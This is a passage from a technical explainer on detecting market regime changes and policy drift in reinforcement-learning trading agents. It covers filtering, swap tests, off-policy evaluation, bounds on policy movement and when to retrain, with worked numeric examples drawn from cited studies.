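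A *permutation test* then checks whether the distance is unusually large. It pools the points, divides them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance, many times over. The p-value is the share of random divisions that give a distance at least as large as the original one. The six points in the example can be divided in 20 ways, and only the original division and its mirror image give a distance of 3, so the p-value is 0.1. With only three points on each side, the p-value can therefore never fall below 0.05, however far apart the two groups are.

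Liu and colleagues tested the detector in scenarios from a first-person shooting game, where they changed the lighting, the number of enemies or the shape of the map. They scored it with F1, which combines *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, and *recall*, the share of changes detected:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

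The new detector scored between 0.78 and 0.95 in four scenarios. The same test with KL divergence scored between 0.50 and 0.70, and a detector that compared short-term and long-term rewards scored between 0.35 and 0.80. The new detector scored lowest when there were fewer enemies, which had less immediate effect on the agent's behaviour than a change in lighting.

The policy kept learning throughout these tests. Liu and colleagues limited the size of each update, but any update can change the policy's behaviour and make two rounds differ even when the environment has not changed. When the number of environmental changes rose from two to nine, the F1 score fell from 0.89 to 0.56. Liu and colleagues suggest that the policy no longer had time to settle between changes, which left its behaviour erratic.

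To use either detector on a continual learner, an operator would have to run a frozen copy of the policy through both periods and compare the resulting sequences. Even then, an alarm might not mean that the best policy has changed, because a run of turbulent days also alters the sequence of states. Edit distances would also miss a higher fee, which changes the best policy but not the frozen trader's states. The behaviour space of Liu and colleagues includes rewards, so it could reflect the fee.

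### Estimating which regime is in force

When a market moves back and forth among a few familiar regimes, the agent mainly needs to know which one applies now. A *hidden Markov model* describes such a market. The regime is not observable and switches at random with fixed probabilities, and each regime makes some observations more likely than others. *Filtering* updates the probability $p_t(k)$ of each regime $k$ whenever a new observation $x_t$ arrives:

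$$p_t(k) = \frac{\ell_k(x_t)\sum_j p_{t-1}(j)\,P_{jk}}{\sum_m \ell_m(x_t)\sum_j p_{t-1}(j)\,P_{jm}}$$

Here $P_{jk}$ is the probability of moving from regime $j$ to regime $k$ in one step, and $\ell_k(x_t)$ is the likelihood of the observation in regime $k$. Suppose the market was calm yesterday with probability 0.9, and each regime lasts another day with probability 0.98. Before today's prices arrive, the probability of a calm market is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.884. If today's move is three times as likely in a stressed market as in a calm one, the probability of a calm market falls to 0.884 / (0.884 + 3 × 0.116), or about 0.72.

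Macrì, Jaimungal and Lillo (2026), in *Deep reinforcement learning for optimal trading with partial information*, measured how much such estimates improve a trading agent's earnings. Their artificial signal tends to return to a long-run level, which switches at random among 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. An agent that knew the current level earned an average of 110.2 per test, and one that knew only the signal and its own position earned 8.8. Adding a neural network's estimates of the probability of each level raised the average to 25.7. Adding a forecast of the signal's next value instead did not help, and the average was 8.7. Unlike a single-number forecast, the probabilities also show how uncertain the current level is.

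More history did not always improve the estimates. The average total variation distance between the network's probabilities and those of the exact filter was 0.16 with the last five observations as input, 0.07 with 20, and 0.12 with 100. Training the network also required examples labelled with the true regime, which only a simulation can supply.

If the agent's observation includes a filter's estimates of the regime probabilities, a switch between known regimes changes the best action but not the best policy. Without this input, the same switch could require a new policy. This works only for regimes in the model, because the filter always divides its probability among those, even if none of them fits. An operator can check for a missing regime by recording how likely each observation was under the model as a whole. A long run of improbable observations suggests a regime that the model lacks.

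Macrì and colleagues also applied the method to a single signal that combined the shares of Intel and an exchange-traded fund of semiconductor companies. From prices recorded every second over about a week in 2025, they estimated two regimes, each with a probability of 0.9998 of continuing for another second. This implies that a regime lasts 5,000 seconds on average, or 83 minutes. Because the probability is rounded to four decimal places, the average could be anywhere from 67 to 111 minutes.

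Such persistence makes a filter slow to detect a switch. If the filter assigns all its probability to the current regime, a single observation has to be about 5,000 times as likely in the other regime to make the two equally probable. Some of the estimated persistence may come from the signal itself, which takes about 32 minutes to move halfway back to its long-run level. A slow-moving series divided into high and low values will appear to have persistent regimes even if it has none.

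The trading test covered a single day. The agent with regime probabilities made a profit of 1.30 in units of the rescaled signal, while three other strategies lost between 0.15 and 0.64. Its average reward per step was 1.07 basis points (hundredths of a percent), with a standard error of 0.93, so the profit could easily be luck.

### Change points in a series that changes smoothly

Some markets have neither clear regimes nor clear breaks. In an example from *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments* (Hamadanian and colleagues, 2025), making a change-point detector slightly more sensitive on a smooth series produced 34 change points, none of them meaningful.

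A simple calculation shows why the number of change points is arbitrary in such a series. Many detectors divide a series into segments with constant averages and add a penalty $\beta$ for each segment, so that they do not create too many. Suppose $n$ readings rise steadily by a total of $R$ standard deviations of noise. Dividing the rise into $m$ equal segments leaves a squared error of about $nR^2/12m^2$, so the best number of segments is the one that minimises

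$$\frac{nR^2}{12m^2} + \beta m, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad m = \left(\frac{nR^2}{6\beta}\right)^{1/3}$$

For 250 daily readings that rise by six standard deviations, a penalty of 10 gives about five segments, and a penalty of 1.25 gives about eleven. The market has changed a little every day, so neither number corresponds to anything in it. If the penalty is too low, the detector also splits the data because of random noise, and the number of change points can rise much faster than the formula predicts.

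A simple distance between contexts avoids the need to find a date. If volatility in an earlier period averaged 0.4 percent with a standard deviation of 0.1, a day at 0.7 percent is three standard deviations away. For several variables at once, the usual measure is

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ contains the earlier averages and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. Hamadanian and colleagues' learning algorithm, LCPO, uses a distance of this general kind to identify past experience that differs from current conditions.

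The distance still needs a threshold, but a small error in setting it usually has a small effect. If volatility rises steadily from 0.3 to 1.0 percent over 250 days, raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.70 percent delays the alarm by 18 days. Noise can push daily readings back and forth across the threshold, so an operator may prefer to average them over several days.

A distance computed on context measures only how unfamiliar conditions are. It cannot detect that familiar conditions have begun to lead to different outcomes, a limit that Sanderink proved for monitors of inputs. It also does not date a real break. The date matters when an exchange changes its fees or matching rules overnight, but the operator can usually learn it from the exchange's announcement.

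### Scoring detectors without labelled market history

Nobody knows exactly when most past market regimes began and ended, so real prices lack the labels needed to score a detector. In *ProteuS*, Suárez-Cetrulo, Cervantes and Quintana (2025) address this with a simulator that generates realistic price series with known regime changes. They took five-minute prices of four exchange-traded funds from January 2020, covering US shares, preferred shares, property and international bonds. They fitted an ARMA-GARCH model to each fund, which describes how returns depend on earlier returns and how volatility clusters. Each fitted model serves as one market regime.

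The simulator switches regime every 5,000 steps, or about 64 trading days of six and a half hours. During a switch, it blends returns from the old and new models, shifting weight from the old to the new. Abrupt switches take 100 steps, a little over a trading day, and gradual ones take 1,000, or about 13 trading days. Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues generated 30 series of 1.5 million steps, each with 300 switches, and set aside the first third for tuning. They did not score any detectors.

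The four regimes' returns overlapped considerably in the original data and even more in the simulated series, and a standard clustering method failed to recover the four groups. A detector may therefore score poorly on these data because the regimes are too similar to distinguish. Comparing it with an exact filter that knows the four models would show how much better any detector could do.

To score a detector, an analyst has to decide how soon after a change an alarm must come to count as correct. Suppose the limit is 1,000 steps and the test data contain 200 changes. A detector that raises 250 alarms and detects 150 of the changes, with one correct alarm for each, has a precision of 0.60, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 score of 0.67. An alarm that went off every 1,000 steps would detect all 200 changes with a precision of 0.20 and an F1 score of 0.33, so a useful detector has to score well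 above 0.33. The analyst should also report the average delay, since an alarm after ten steps and one after 900 count equally toward F1.

All 30 series change regime at the same multiples of 5,000 steps, so a detector that learned this interval from the tuning data could score almost perfectly without using prices. Random dates would prevent this. For gradual changes, the analyst has to choose either the start of the transition or its midpoint, about six trading days later, as the change date.

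ProteuS labels changes in how prices behave, but these changes may not alter the best policy. Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues chose funds with average returns near zero to keep the simulated prices from exploding. If, in two regimes, fees exceed whatever an agent could earn from patterns other than the average return, the best policy in both is not to trade, and the agent doesn't need to respond to a switch between them.

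An analyst could adapt the benchmark by finding the best policy for each regime, after fees, and measuring how much less the old policy earns after each switch. If the old policy would earn 5 dollars a day in the new regime and the best policy would earn 35, missing the change for all 64 days costs 1,920 dollars. If a change sets off an alarm but does not alter the best policy, the operator loses only the time needed to check the alarm, provided that retraining is not automatic.

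## Separating policy drift from a response to new conditions

Suppose the agent that distinguishes calm markets from stressed ones used to buy on 52 percent of days and now buys on 32.5 percent. This change alone doesn't show that its policy has drifted, because the same policy could buy less often if the mix of calm and stressed days changed.

Testing the first premise requires enough data. If days are independent, the difference between the purchase rates in two quarters of 62 trading days each has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. A fall of 19.5 points is therefore probably real, but a fall of 12 could easily be chance.

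The second premise omits the policy's inputs. Behaviour depends on both the policy and its inputs, so a change in the inputs can have the same effect as a change in the policy. The argument therefore fails even when its conclusion is true. The opposite argument, that the agent must be responding to stressed days because they have become more common, fails for the same reason.

### Running both policies on both sets of inputs

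A *swap test* separates the two causes. The operator takes the old and new versions of the policy and the recorded inputs from before and after the change, and runs each version on each record. Suppose the share of calm days has fallen from 80 to 50 percent and the probability of buying on a calm day from 0.60 to 0.45, while the probability on a stressed day is still 0.20. The four results are:

| | Old inputs (80% calm) | New inputs (50% calm) |
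|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 52% | 40% |
| New policy | 40% | 32.5% |

The live agent produced the 52 and the 32.5 percent. Changing only the policy lowers the purchase rate by 12 points, and changing only the inputs also lowers it by 12. The two changes interact, so the total is less than 24:

$$-12 - 12 + 4.5 = -19.5$$

The new policy buys less than the old policy only on calm days, which are now less frequent. Its effect is therefore −12 points on the old inputs but −7.5 on the new ones. An owner who wants a single figure for each cause can split the interaction equally, which gives −9.75 points each. The equal split is only a convention, so the operator should also report the four original results.

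Both records are necessary because a change in policy can show up in only one of them. In the earlier example of offsetting changes, the new policy bought with probability 0.55 in calm markets and 0.40 in stressed ones. Both policies buy on 52 percent of days on the old inputs, but on the new inputs the new policy buys on 47.5 percent of days and the old policy on 40 percent.

If one of the four runs is missing, a change of policity can again be confused with a change of market. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (Liotet, 2023) compares an expert EUR/USD policy with a policy trained to imitate it. The imitator's trading pattern was very similar to the expert's in 2016 and 2017, the training years, but less so in 2019. There are two maps of the imitator's trades but only one of the expert's, so one of the two comparisons mixes a change of policy with a change of market.

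Running the new policy on old inputs can show what the agent has forgotten, even if the old conditions have gone. Hamadanian and colleagues trained an agent to cross a three-by-three grid in which a trap in the centre was sometimes active. While the trap was active, they kept recording how likely the agent would have been to make the right move in one square without the trap. The agent had learned this move in the first 4,000 rounds of training, and lost it as soon as the trap appeared. When the trap disappeared 12,000 rounds later, the agent took about 2,000 rounds to recover. The loss could not be seen in the agent's scores while the trap was active, because they did not depend on that move. Learning to avoid the trap was warranted, but the agent had no reason to forget the shorter route, since it could always see whether the trap was active.

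A trading agent's own position is an input that the policy helps to create, so each version should start with the same holding and then build up its own positions as the recorded prices unfold. The date can also be an input. Another of Liotet's agents uses a network that receives only the time and sets the trading rule's parameters for that day, so the same prices can lead to different trades on different dates. Fixing the date in the swap test isolates the effect of retraining, while letting it vary also captures changes that the network makes by design.

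### Whether the new policy does better

A swap test on purchase rates shows how much the policy contributed to a change, but not whether that contribution was justified. To check this, the operator can repeat the test using profit after costs instead of purchase rates, and compare the two policy versions on current inputs.

An experiment with simulated market makers shows why the comparison has to use present conditions. Ragel and Challet (2024), in *Consistent time travel for realistic interactions with historical data*, trained agents on four days of orders for shares in the energy company Total. Some agents learned from the orders in their historical sequence. Others learned from a replay that jumped to a different moment in the data when the agent's own orders would have altered the market. Ragel and Challet then tested both groups on both kinds of replay, using days outside the training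 data. The average gains per decision were:

| | Sequential replay | Replay with jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Agents trained on sequential replay | 7.6 | 11.7 |
| Agents trained on replay with jumps | 6.1 | 13.2 |

Switching from the first group of agents to the second loses 1.5 in the environment where the first group trained and gains 1.5 in the environment where the second group trained. Splitting the interaction equally would give the policy an effect of zero, even though switching would have been right if the market had changed from the first group's environment to the second's. However, a swap test should use frozen versions, and these agents kept learning during the tests.

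A small trader's owner can run the comparison on recorded prices, as Liotet does for EUR/USD, and recalculate only the positions, fees and profits.

Using the same prices for both versions also removes much of the noise. Suppose the daily profit on a full position has a standard deviation of 500 dollars, and the versions' positions differ by one full unit on 7.5 percent of days, as they would in the example if both used the same random draws. The difference in their daily profits then has a standard deviation of about 137 dollars. Detecting an average advantage of 10 dollars a day, with a 5 percent false alarm rate and 80 percent power, takes about 1,160 days, or 4.6 years. Comparing profits from two separate periods would take about 124 years of data from each. Even with replay, there may not be enough recent history to show whether a modest change was warranted.

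The test prices should also be new to both versions. A recently retrained policy has an unfair advantage on prices it learned from, as does any policy whose designers used those prices to choose its settings. When Liotet chose settings on data from 2009 to 2012, the time-dependent agent did worse than most of the alternatives in 2017 to 2020. The agent did about as well as the alternatives when Liotet chose settings on the test periods themselves.

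### Estimating what the old policy would have earned

Recorded prices alone are not enough to compare a large agent's old and new policies, because the agent's own orders helped produce those prices. *Off-policy evaluation* uses data collected under one policy to estimate what another would earn. After a policy change, current data come from the new policy, so the operator has to estimate what the old one would have earned in its place.

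The basic method is *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to episodes that the old policy would have been more likely to produce. In the form given by Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, with the two policies named to fit this case, the estimate is

$$\hat{J}(\pi_{\text{old}}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}$$

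where $n$ is the number of recorded episodes, $H$ the number of decisions in each and $G_i$ the total discounted reward of episode $i$. The weight $w_i$ compares how likely the two policies were to take the actions in that episode. In the example, a calm day on which the new policy bought contributes a factor of 0.60/0.45 = 1.33, and one on which it did not buy contributes 0.40/0.55 = 0.73. Stressed days contribute a factor of 1, because the policies agree on them.

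The estimate is right on average as long as the new policy gives some probability to every action the old one might take. Systems that make one-off decisions often take a few random actions to ensure this, but these are costly in a live market.

Even when the data cover every action, the weights can become extremely uneven because each is a product of many factors. A common rule of thumb is to divide the number of episodes by the average squared weight, which estimates how many episodes run under the old policy would be as informative. That average is 1.09 for a single calm day and 5.7 for 20 of them, so 100 episodes with 20 calm days each are as informative as about 18 run under the old policy. For a year with 125 calm days, the average is about 53,000, so an operator would need about 53,000 such years of data to learn as much as from running the old policy for one year.

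Jiang and Xie's general upper bound on the error of importance sampling grows with the square root of $C^H/n$, where $C$ is the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities for the same action, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $n$ is the number of episodes. Over long episodes, the bound is useful only if $C$ is very close to 1, meaning the policies are nearly identical. Importance sampling is therefore least reliable when the policy has drifted a lot. It works much better for executing individual orders, which provides thousands of short episodes, than for managing a currency position that runs all year.

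According to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the length of an episode, even in the simplest problems. Jiang and Xie give an example with one state and two actions, where the data come from choosing actions at random. To evaluate a policy that always takes the first action, importance sampling can use only the episodes in which every random choice was that action. If an episode has 20 decisions, about one in a million qualifies. Yet a modest number of decisions would be enough to estimate each action's average reward.

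*Fitted-Q evaluation* makes use of this by learning from single steps. It resembles the fitted Q-iteration that Li and colleagues use in their test for changes in $Q$, but it averages over the actions of the policy under evaluation instead of taking the best action:

$$f_k = \arg\min_f \sum \Big[f(s,a) - r - \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{old}}(a' \mid s')\, f_{k-1}(s',a')\Big]^2$$

Here $f_{k-1}$ is the estimate from the previous round. The data need to cover the states and actions that the old policy would reach, but not its complete sequences of decisions. However, the method requires a stronger assumption about the functions available for the fit. Jiang and Xie point out that including the correct answer among them is often not enough. The functions should also be able to represent the targets in every round, which is hard to check in a market.

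### How far the best policy could have moved

An operator who cannot estimate profits precisely can instead ask how large a policy change the market could justify. Wang and colleagues derive such a limit for the *soft-optimal* policy, which is the best policy when the objective includes a bonus for randomness. This policy gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\mu}$, where $\mu$ is the weight of the bonus. When $\mu$ is small, the policy almost always takes the highest-value action.

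The limit follows from two facts. A change in rewards or transitions affects every future step, so it can alter $Q$ by up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times its size. A change in $Q$ can then alter the action probabilities by up to $1/\mu$ times its own size. Together these give

$$\max_s \sum_a \big|\pi^*_t(a \mid s) - \pi^*_{t-1}(a \mid s)\big| \;\le\; \frac{b_t}{\mu(1-\gamma)}, \qquad b_t = \Delta^r_t + \gamma V_{\max}\Delta^P_t$$

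Here $\pi^*_t$ is the soft-optimal policy at time $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $\Delta^r_t$ is the largest change in the reward for any state and action. $\Delta^P_t$ is the largest change in the transition probabilities for any state and action, measured as the sum of their absolute changes. $V_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the size of the optimal value function. The left side measures how far the soft-optimal policy moves in the state where it moves most.

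With $b_t = 0.001$, $\mu = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is 0.1. By the same measure, the policy moved 0.30 when its probability of buying on calm days fell from 0.60 to 0.45. If the old policy was soft-optimal in the old market, the new one must therefore be at least 0.20 from the soft-optimal policy in the new market. If the old policy was not soft-optimal, the larger movement could have corrected an earlier error.

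With $\mu = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the same market change gives a limit of 10, which is useless because the largest possible distance is 2.

Changes in transitions make the limit even looser, because $V_{\max}$ grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$. With rewards between −1 and 1, three actions and the more favourable settings, $V_{\max}$ is about 11. A change of 0.01 in the transition probabilities, which few owners could detect in market data, then makes $b_t$ about 0.1 and the limit about 10.

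The limit is most useful after a known change of rules. If the EUR/USD trader's fee rises from one dollar to five and prices move as before, a switch from fully short to fully long costs eight dollars more, so $b_t$ is eight dollars. With $\mu$ at 100 dollars and $\gamma$ at 0.9, the limit is 0.8. The higher fee could therefore justify a movement of 0.30, but this does not prove that the fee was the reason for it.

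In most other cases, nobody knows $b_t$. Wang and colleagues measure it in simulations where they introduce the changes themselves, then learn how it relates to the agent's prediction errors. They add a safety margin so that the estimate of $b_t$ is high enough in, say, 95 percent of new cases, provided these resemble the simulations. Their experiments covered control tasks such as simulated walking. For a trading agent, ordinary volatility could also raise prediction errors, and no simulation can guarantee that the next market change will resemble earlier ones.

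### When the agent cannot see the whole situation

All these methods become less reliable when the agent's observations omit something important. Suppose buying on a calm day earns an average of 40 dollars when a large seller is inactive and loses an average of 60 when the seller is active, but the agent cannot see the seller. If the seller is active on 20 percent of calm days, buying earns an average of 20 dollars. If the share rises to 50 percent, buying loses an average of 10 dollars, so the best response to a calm day reverses even though calm days look the same to the agent.

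The swap test still measures how far the policy has moved, and replay may show that buying less is now better. Neither shows whether the market has changed permanently or the seller is only active more often for a while. Buying less may be warranted this month but could become a mistake as soon as the seller leaves.

Importance sampling handles hidden context better than fitted-Q evaluation does, because it uses complete episodes and does not require the observed state to contain everything relevant. However, its estimates are much noisier.

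The hidden factor may even be the agent's own behaviour. Liotet studied agents whose actions take effect after a delay. If such an agent's observation omits its pending orders, the same observation can lead to different outcomes depending on what those orders are, so a stable environment appears to change. If policy drift makes the agent send more orders, the operator may see outcomes change and wrongly blame the market. Including the pending orders in the observation solves this problem.

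### Conditions that have no precedent

Suppose the new period also contains a crash that lasts for 10 percent of days. On those days, the old policy would have bought with a probability of 0.05, and the new one buys with a probability of 0.70, which adds 6.5 percentage points to the new policy's overall purchase rate. Because the old inputs contain no crash, all 6.5 points count as interaction, and an equal split would attribute half of them to the market, even though both policies faced the same crash in the test and only their responses differed. Reporting results separately for each type of market avoids this confusion.

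Judging which response was better is harder. The old policy's probability of 0.05 may not reflect anything it learned from similar conditions, because a neural network produces a probability for any input, however unfamiliar. Replay can show what each version would have earned in this crash, but a single crash is weak evidence about the next one. Even a small agent might not have been able to trade at the recorded prices, since few buyers may remain when a market collapses.

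### Markets that react to the agent

If other traders respond to the agent, its policy affects its inputs as well as its actions. Suppose 60 percent of days would have been calm under the old policy, and the new policy's trading reduced this to 50 percent. With 60 percent calm days, the old policy would have bought on 44 percent of days. The full effect of the policy change is a fall from 44 to 32.5 percent, or 11.5 points, but the swap test on the new inputs measures only 7.5 points of it. Nobody can observe the 60 percent figure, because the old policy did not remain in use.

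Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, showed that the testing method can change how an order appears to affect prices. In a replay of historical orders, they repeatedly added an order to buy twice as many shares as were on offer at the best price. The price jumped and then moved back towards its original path, because the recorded orders kept arriving as before. They also placed large orders in a simulated market of 100 simple traders who responded to current prices. They ran each simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with the order and once without, and found that the order moved the price to a new level, where it settled. They considered this result more consistent with existing models of price impact, but did not conclude that either method was generally better.

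An operator could run the old and new policies in paired simulations to estimate their full effects. The estimates would depend on how realistically the simulated traders behave.

Researchers disagree about when an agent is small enough for ordinary replay. *Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (2022) treats replay as accurate if small orders do not change later orders too much. Ragel and Challet object that order books are very sensitive to single events. Their method, replay with jumps, searches the same day for another moment when the gap between the best buying and selling prices was similar and the same side of the market offered more shares. The agent's orders must also match changes that occurred soon after that moment. The replay continues from there, so the agent faces a reaction that real traders had to similar events. But the two moments can still differ in many other ways,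 and Ragel and Challet did not check the results against live trading.

Assumptions about price impact can change which of two policies looks better. Suppose the old version earns 100 dollars a day before trading costs and pays 15, while the new one earns 120 with orders twice as large. If costs are proportional to order size, the new version pays 30 and nets 90 dollars, compared with 85 for the old one. Under the common square-root rule, the cost per share grows with the square root of the order size, so the new version pays about 42 dollars and nets only 78. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) reports that the ranking of learning algorithms changed in this way when its simulations replaced flat fees with a more realistic model of impact.

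An agent's true price impact is hard to learn from its own records. *Adaptive Execution* (2012) points out that models of price impact need retuning as trading venues and participants change, and that learning about impact requires trading. An agent that overestimates its impact may trade less and so collect less of the evidence that would correct the error. From outside, the reduced trading can look like a sensible response to a less liquid market.

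A live trial can help separate drift from a response to new conditions. If the firm randomly assigns orders to the old and new versions of the policy, both face similar conditions on average. The two versions still share one market, so one version's orders can affect the prices the other gets.

The table below matches common patterns of evidence to diagnoses. It applies when the differences are larger than chance and normal variation between training runs would produce.

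| Do the two versions act differently on the same inputs? | Other evidence | Most likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No | The mix of inputs has changed, but results in each type of market have not | Response to new conditions without policy drift |
| No | The same inputs now lead to worse results, and a retrained policy would earn clearly more | Staleness |
| No | The same inputs now lead to worse results, and a retrained policy would earn little more | Smaller opportunity in the market |
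| Yes | The new version earns more under present conditions and stays within its limits | Warranted change |
| Yes | The new version earns no more under present conditions | Unwarranted drift |
| Yes | The new version earns more but breaks a limit | Unwarranted drift, despite the profit |
| Yes, but only in conditions that are now rare | The new version earns less when those conditions are replayed | Loss of earlier behaviour |
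| Yes or no | Results after the same observations change with something the agent cannot see | Hidden context, which may be temporary |
| Yes | The better version depends on the assumed price impact | Policy drift, but no verdict on whether it was warranted |
| Yes | The data contain too few examples of the relevant states or actions | Policy drift, but no verdict on whether it was warranted |

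## When to retrain, and on which data

Retraining can restore a stale policy, but each new version costs money to train, test and approve, and it may change behaviour that was still good. Suppose a policy's daily profit falls by another 20 cents with each day since its last training, and retraining restores it at a cost of 250 dollars. If the owner retrains every $n$ days, the average cost per day is

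$$\frac{0.2\,n}{2} + \frac{250}{n}$$

The sum is lowest at $n = \sqrt{2 \times 250 / 0.2} = 50$ days, when staleness and retraining each cost 5 dollars a day. If the profit fell four times as fast, the best interval would be 25 days. Moderate errors in the interval add little cost. For example, retraining every 100 days would cost 12.50 dollars a day instead of 10.

Real policies decay at uncertain and uneven rates, so *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats retraining as a decision under uncertainty. Its method forecasts how the old and new models will perform, then compares the total costs of retraining and waiting, both taken at a chosen quantile. A cautious operator can choose a quantile that gives more weight to bad outcomes. Most operators use a simpler rule, either a fixed schedule or an alarm.

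### Schedules against alarms

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining triggered by either of two alarms that monitor a model's errors. One alarm triggers retraining when the average error over the last 200 predictions exceeds a threshold. The other, ADWIN, compares older and newer errors and triggers retraining when their averages differ by more than chance would likely explain. The models were simple linear classifiers, and the data were artificial streams, network traffic and loan records.

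Each artificial stream had 10,000 examples, and the rule linking inputs to answers changed halfway through. It changed at once, gradually over 1,000 steps, or back and forth every 1,000 steps. Each run allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and a new model took between 11 and 520 steps to go live. When the classifier stayed frozen between retrainings, its average accuracy after the change was:

| | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
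|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule won clearly under abrupt and gradual change. The error threshold did better under recurring change, but that difference could be chance.

The alarms did worse than the schedule mainly because they triggered their limited retrainings at the wrong times. When new models went live quickly, the error threshold triggered an average of 11.7 retrainings before the change and none after it. The threshold was probably too close to the normal error rate of 23.8 percent. An average over 200 predictions has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the threshold of 27 percent was only about one standard error above normal, and chance alone would push the average over it about one time in seven. A higher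 threshold or a minimum interval between retrainings might have narrowed the schedule's lead. After an abrupt change, accuracy with the error threshold was 22 points higher when new models took 520 steps to go live than when they went live quickly, because the delay kept the threshold from using up the retrainings early.

ADWIN had the opposite problem. Under gradual change, it used only 30 percent of its allotted retrainings because errors rose too slowly for recent ones to differ sharply from older ones.

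Delay in deploying a new model can also make a system miss scheduled retrainings. With 20 retrainings planned, one was due every 500 steps. A model that took 520 steps to go live was still in preparation when the next retraining was due, so the system skipped every second one. A trading firm that retrains weekly but needs eight days for testing and approval would have the same problem.

When the classifier learned from every example as it arrived, it made little difference whether retraining was scheduled or triggered by an alarm. Accuracy on the artificial streams was between 77.1 and 77.4 percent with each of the three methods and with no retraining. With frozen classifiers, the best method averaged 65.8 percent. This is good evidence for continual learning where correct answers arrive immediately, as they did in all of Dasari's experiments.

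### Alarms that watch the inputs

An alarm on the inputs can react before any outcomes are known. Shikhman (2026), in *Entropy-Triggered Retraining as Nonequilibrium Entropy Production in Deployed Machine Learning Systems*, estimated the KL divergence between recent inputs and those from the last retraining. The system retrained when this figure rose more than two standard deviations above its own moving average. Shikhman compared this with retraining at every step, using logistic regression on four data streams. The scores are log losses, which penalise confident mistakes, so lower is better:

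| | Loss, retraining at every step | Loss, retraining on an alarm | Retrainings on an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 0.559 | 0.561 | 30 (15% of steps) |
| US share fund (SPY) | 0.698 | 0.702 | 90 (2.0%) |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.646 | 0.638 | 68 (2.7%) |
| Heartbeat recordings | 0.129 | 0.322 | 76 (1.5%) |

The alarm avoided at least 85 percent of the retrainings and lost little accuracy on the first three streams. But the financial result is almost no help in deciding when to retrain. The model predicted whether SPY would rise the next day, and both versions had a higher loss than the 0.693 of a forecaster that always gave a probability of one half. The comparison also doesn't include the losses of a model that never retrained, so it doesn't show how much the alarm helped on any of the streams.

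On the heartbeat recordings, the alarm missed important changes. Shikhman attributes this to changes in the link between measurements and diagnoses, which an alarm that monitors only the inputs cannot detect.

The moving average can also hide a steady rise in the divergence, as can a CUSUM baseline that follows recent readings. Without noise, the score settles at 1, below the alarm level of 2, however steep the rise is.

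### When the model also chooses actions

Both Dasari and Shikhman studied predictors. A classifier can be trained on the correct answer whatever it predicted, but a trading agent observes the reward only for the action it took. Data from the old policy may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of a new one, unless the agent is small enough for ordinary replay.

Trading rewards are also much noisier than classification errors. In Dasari's artificial streams, an abrupt change raised the frozen classifier's error rate from about 24 to 51 percent, a rise of about nine standard errors over 200 predictions. If the EUR/USD trader lost its entire edge, its profit over 200 days would fall by only 0.9 standard errors. A performance alarm that works well for a classifier may therefore be useless for a daily trader.

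Changing the policy can itself cost money. If the old version is fully long and the new one would be fully short, the owner pays to reverse the position, which can be expensive for a large fund. The new version's returns may also have a different average and volatility, so the operator has to reset the baseline of any performance alarm after each retraining.

A better trigger would depend on the expected gain from retraining. *AMUSE* (Chislett, Vallejos and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train such a rule for updating classifiers. In simulated episodes of change, the reward for each update was the new classifier's gain in accuracy over the old one, minus a fixed penalty, and the reward for waiting was zero. The rule achieved accuracy comparable to existing methods with fewer updates, but only in simulated data. Its initial training requires a realistic model of how conditions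 change, which is hard to build for a market with few past crises.

Few trading studies compare retraining frequencies, and such comparisons are especially hard to find for reinforcement-learning traders. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025), for example, retrained yearly because monthly retraining would have taken too much computing.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading*, compared retrained trading agents with frozen ones. In experiments dating from 2021, they trained five algorithms on daily data for 20 large US companies from 2000 to 2018 and tested them on 2019 and 2020. They kept one version of each algorithm frozen and retrained another on all earlier data before each new segment of the test period.

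| Algorithm | Sharpe ratio, trained once | Sharpe ratio, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| PPO | 1.09 | 1.30 |
| DDPG | 1.38 | 1.09 |
| TD3 | 1.37 | 1.27 |
| SAC | 1.33 | 1.28 |

In Wang and Zhang's results, retraining raised the Sharpe ratio for two algorithms and lowered it for three. A Sharpe ratio measured over two years has a standard error of about 0.7. Comparing two versions of an algorithm on the same prices removes some of this noise, but Wang and Zhang do not report how much results varied between training runs, so even the largest difference could be luck. They suggest that DDPG did worse after retraining because its settings suited the original training period but not every later one.

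Results for other market models are mixed. *ML-Based Bidding Price Prediction for Pay-As-Bid Ancillary Services Markets* (2025) tested weekly and monthly retraining of price forecasts for Germany's reserve-power auctions. Retraining raised revenue slightly for some models and lowered it for others. The retrained models had little new data to learn from because the test period was only a seventh of the dataset. Iacovides, Zhou and Mandic (2026) report in *FinSMART* consistent gains from retraining a language model that rates financial news and learns from the market's reaction.

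### How much history to use

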